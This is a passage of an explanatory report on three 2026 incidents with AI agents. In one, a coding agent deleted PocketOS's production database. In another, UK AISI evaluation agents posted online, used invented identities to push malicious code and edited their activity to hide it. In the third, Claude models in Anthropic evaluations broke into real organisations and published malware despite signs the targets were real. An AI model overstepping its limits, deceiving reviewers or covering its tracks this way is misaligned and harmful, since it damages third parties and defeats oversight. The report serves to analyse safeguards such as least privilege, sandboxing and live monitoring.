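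*Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, from Biometric Update, quotes the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson as saying at an October 2026 conference that consumers' protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules. Neither those rules nor a mandate clearly helps Maria with the €79 ticket, because she authorised a purchase up to €80 and the railway delivered what the agent ordered. Unless the railway was responsible for the false notice, she would probably have to seek the €40 from whoever planted it or from the company that provides her agent.

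## When the assumption was wrong: three incidents of 2026

Maria's mandate was written for one purchase, but many everyday credentials give much more access than their intended job requires. In April 2026, one of them let a coding agent delete a company's production database.

### PocketOS: a token meant for domain names

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token from a file unrelated to the task. The volume held the production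 database, and the deletion took nine seconds. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April.

Crane had relied partly on written instructions. Cursor's standing prompt and PocketOS's project rules both contained warnings against destructive actions, but no software enforced the warnings. The rule the agent later cited was about git, the version control program, so read literally, it did not cover databases.

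Crane had also assumed that the token could do only what he created it for, which was to add and remove custom domain names. He did not know that it could delete volumes. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that this token had access to the whole account, that narrower ones existed, and that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he describes are limited to one project or environment, while Crane wanted tokens limited to particular operations. A token for managing the production site's domains would presumably have been tied to the production environment, so it might still have been able to delete the database there.

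Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data, so permission to delete the data was also permission to delete the backups. The newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

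The data was later recovered. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters, and Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* reports that Crane confirmed the recovery. The incident therefore caused days of disruption and emergency work, not the permanent loss that Crane's post describes.

Railway's website let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the API the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API and now delays the deletion of backups too. It also plans to make the scope of each token clearer. Crane wants further changes, including a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself.

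The "confession" in Crane's title is the agent's reply when he asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That fits the events, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its action, because the wording of the question can change the answer.

Nobody has rerun the incident with other settings, so any judgement about what would have prevented it is inference. A token that could only change domain names would certainly have prevented it, as would keeping the token out of files the agent could read. Both measures apply the principle of least privilege. An approval prompt in Cursor seems less dependable, since it would probably have shown a web request with a volume ID and no mention of production. A message from Railway to Crane naming the database would have given him a much better chance to notice the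 mistake. Less autonomy would have helped only if software had made the agent stop at the mismatch, because the written instructions to be careful had no effect. The new 48-hour delay would not have prevented the deletion, but would have made it easy to reverse.

### The UK AI Security Institute: open internet and unstated limits

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents wide permissions. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in July 2026 in which agents tried to solve hacking exercises on simulated networks. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI left internet access open and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block hacking in the public versions. A sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems.

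AISI intended the agents to attack only the simulated network and to use the internet to download tools. But their permissions let them contact anyone online, and AISI had not told them not to. It had not thought such an instruction was clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developer intends. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider it soon enough.

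In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI gives the totals and most of the breakdown by model, and the rest follows by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of 43 is 21%, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it left behind.

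In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press one of the project's maintainers to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, although it says some actions had limited effects.

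The maintainer did better than most of Anthropic's testers, who approved dangerous commands in a test environment. The situations differ a lot, since the maintainer was reviewing a stranger's contribution to a real project. AISI describes the margin as narrow in several cases, because it depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

The activity began on 25 July, and nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran. AISI's general security monitoring flagged an unusual data transfer on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

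Errors in the exercise contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. AISI doubts that this fully explains the behavior, since agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

AISI now requires a justification for internet access and is adding the finer network controls that its other evaluations already had to these exercises. It is also introducing checks that each task has a legitimate solution, and monitoring that can block an action during a run.

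Narrower permissions would probably have prevented most of this, though that too is inference. Blocking whole websites might not have been enough, because developers download tools from the same sites where they publish and discuss code. AISI would have had to allow downloads while blocking posts, messages and new accounts. Live monitoring might have ended the activity on the first day if it had detected the problem quickly enough. Requiring approval only for outgoing messages would not have affected the rest of the exercise, whereas requiring it for every step would have defeated the purpose of measuring what agents can do alone.

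### Anthropic: a sealed environment that was open

AISI knew that its agents could reach the internet, but Anthropic believed its agents could not. Anthropic began checking after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, during an evaluation that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. All six were in or around test environments from Irregular, an outside firm. The prompt described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. Neither company checked the connection before the runs.

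Anthropic had also run the models without their usual cyber safeguards, which it says is safe only if the environment contains the models. The case for removing the safeguards therefore depended on the unchecked belief about the connection. The prompts did not limit where Claude could look for the hidden data it had to retrieve.

A second report, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), followed on 9 September and added a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed.

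| Model | Runs | What it did | When there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and several hundred rows of data from a company it confused with the exercise's fictional target, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's live database | Dismissed the signs and continued |
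| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |

In July, Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The software that Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour before the public registry removed it. Anthropic thinks all 15 installations were by security firms that routinely examine new packages.

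### What Claude's stated belief was worth

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had usually described the targets as simulated in its written reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from that reasoning.

Several experiments with the Mythos 5 transcript led to the change. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's tool calls, one at a time, and they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% as real. Anthropic also restarted the run just before the model committed to publishing the malicious software, and edited the preceding text to make the internet look more real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of restarts,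 up from about 11%, but it took the harmful step about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by the original route.

Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. The internal model's decision to stop is also less reassuring than it first seemed, because it kept attacking in most restarts from the same transcript.

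Anthropic tested which of its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the cyber classifiers in its public Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three. Auto mode's classifier, which does not receive the model's reasoning, would have blocked two. A monitor that did read the reasoning, after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

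### Changes announced in August

Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that it had "been largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks to gain time for live monitoring and stronger sandboxes, as it told Axios in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By the end of August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but as part of an effort that began in April, before it knew about the incidents.

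A new classifier blocks a tool call if a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. It then ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Evaluations run without internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before each one.
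- Before the evaluation, the model looks for weaknesses in the sandbox under close human supervision.
- The tester confirms that the task has a legitimate solution.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are in scope, and sets limits as instructions.
- A live monitor that knows the scope ends any run that violates it.

The point about instructions addresses a false statement in the original prompts, "You do not have internet access." The statement is wrong whenever somebody misconfigures the environment to allow access, and it gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fake. An instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

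An instruction alone is not enough, though. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of restarts when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's scope immediately before a harmful action, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an instruction given at the start of a run may have little influence by the end, while a limit on the network connection does not weaken as the run goes on.

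Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This inference is strong because the models needed the open connection to reach the organisations. More verification would also have prevented the incidents if someone had tested the connection before the runs and closed it. Reviewing transcripts afterwards could have prevented only later incidents, but the January incident happened early enough for such a review to be useful. Reducing autonomy by having a person approve each action would have been impractical across 141,006 runs. Automatically stopping a run when it reached an outside address would have been easier.

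Isolation would not have corrected the models' behaviour. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were willing to about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these simulations predict behaviour on real systems, but the rates are high enough that testers should not rely on a model to respect a limit that nothing else enforces.

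### How often such failures happen

The incidents show how designs can fail, but they do not give a failure rate for agents in general. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Anthropic's July review found breaches in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The first rate is almost 2,000 times the second, but the two measure different things. AISI counted attempts as well as successes, and all its agents had internet access. Anthropic counted only successful intrusions, among runs where access was merely possible.

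The count of incidents is uncertain as well. Anthropic's first search missed one, and the victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found no further case of similar severity. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but it did not say how many runs it had scanned.

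There is even less data for judging the PocketOS case. Crane lists other cases in which Cursor's agents destroyed files or data, but people rarely write about sessions in which nothing went wrong. Nobody has published how many agents can access a token that could delete a production database, or how many of those agents have left the token unused.
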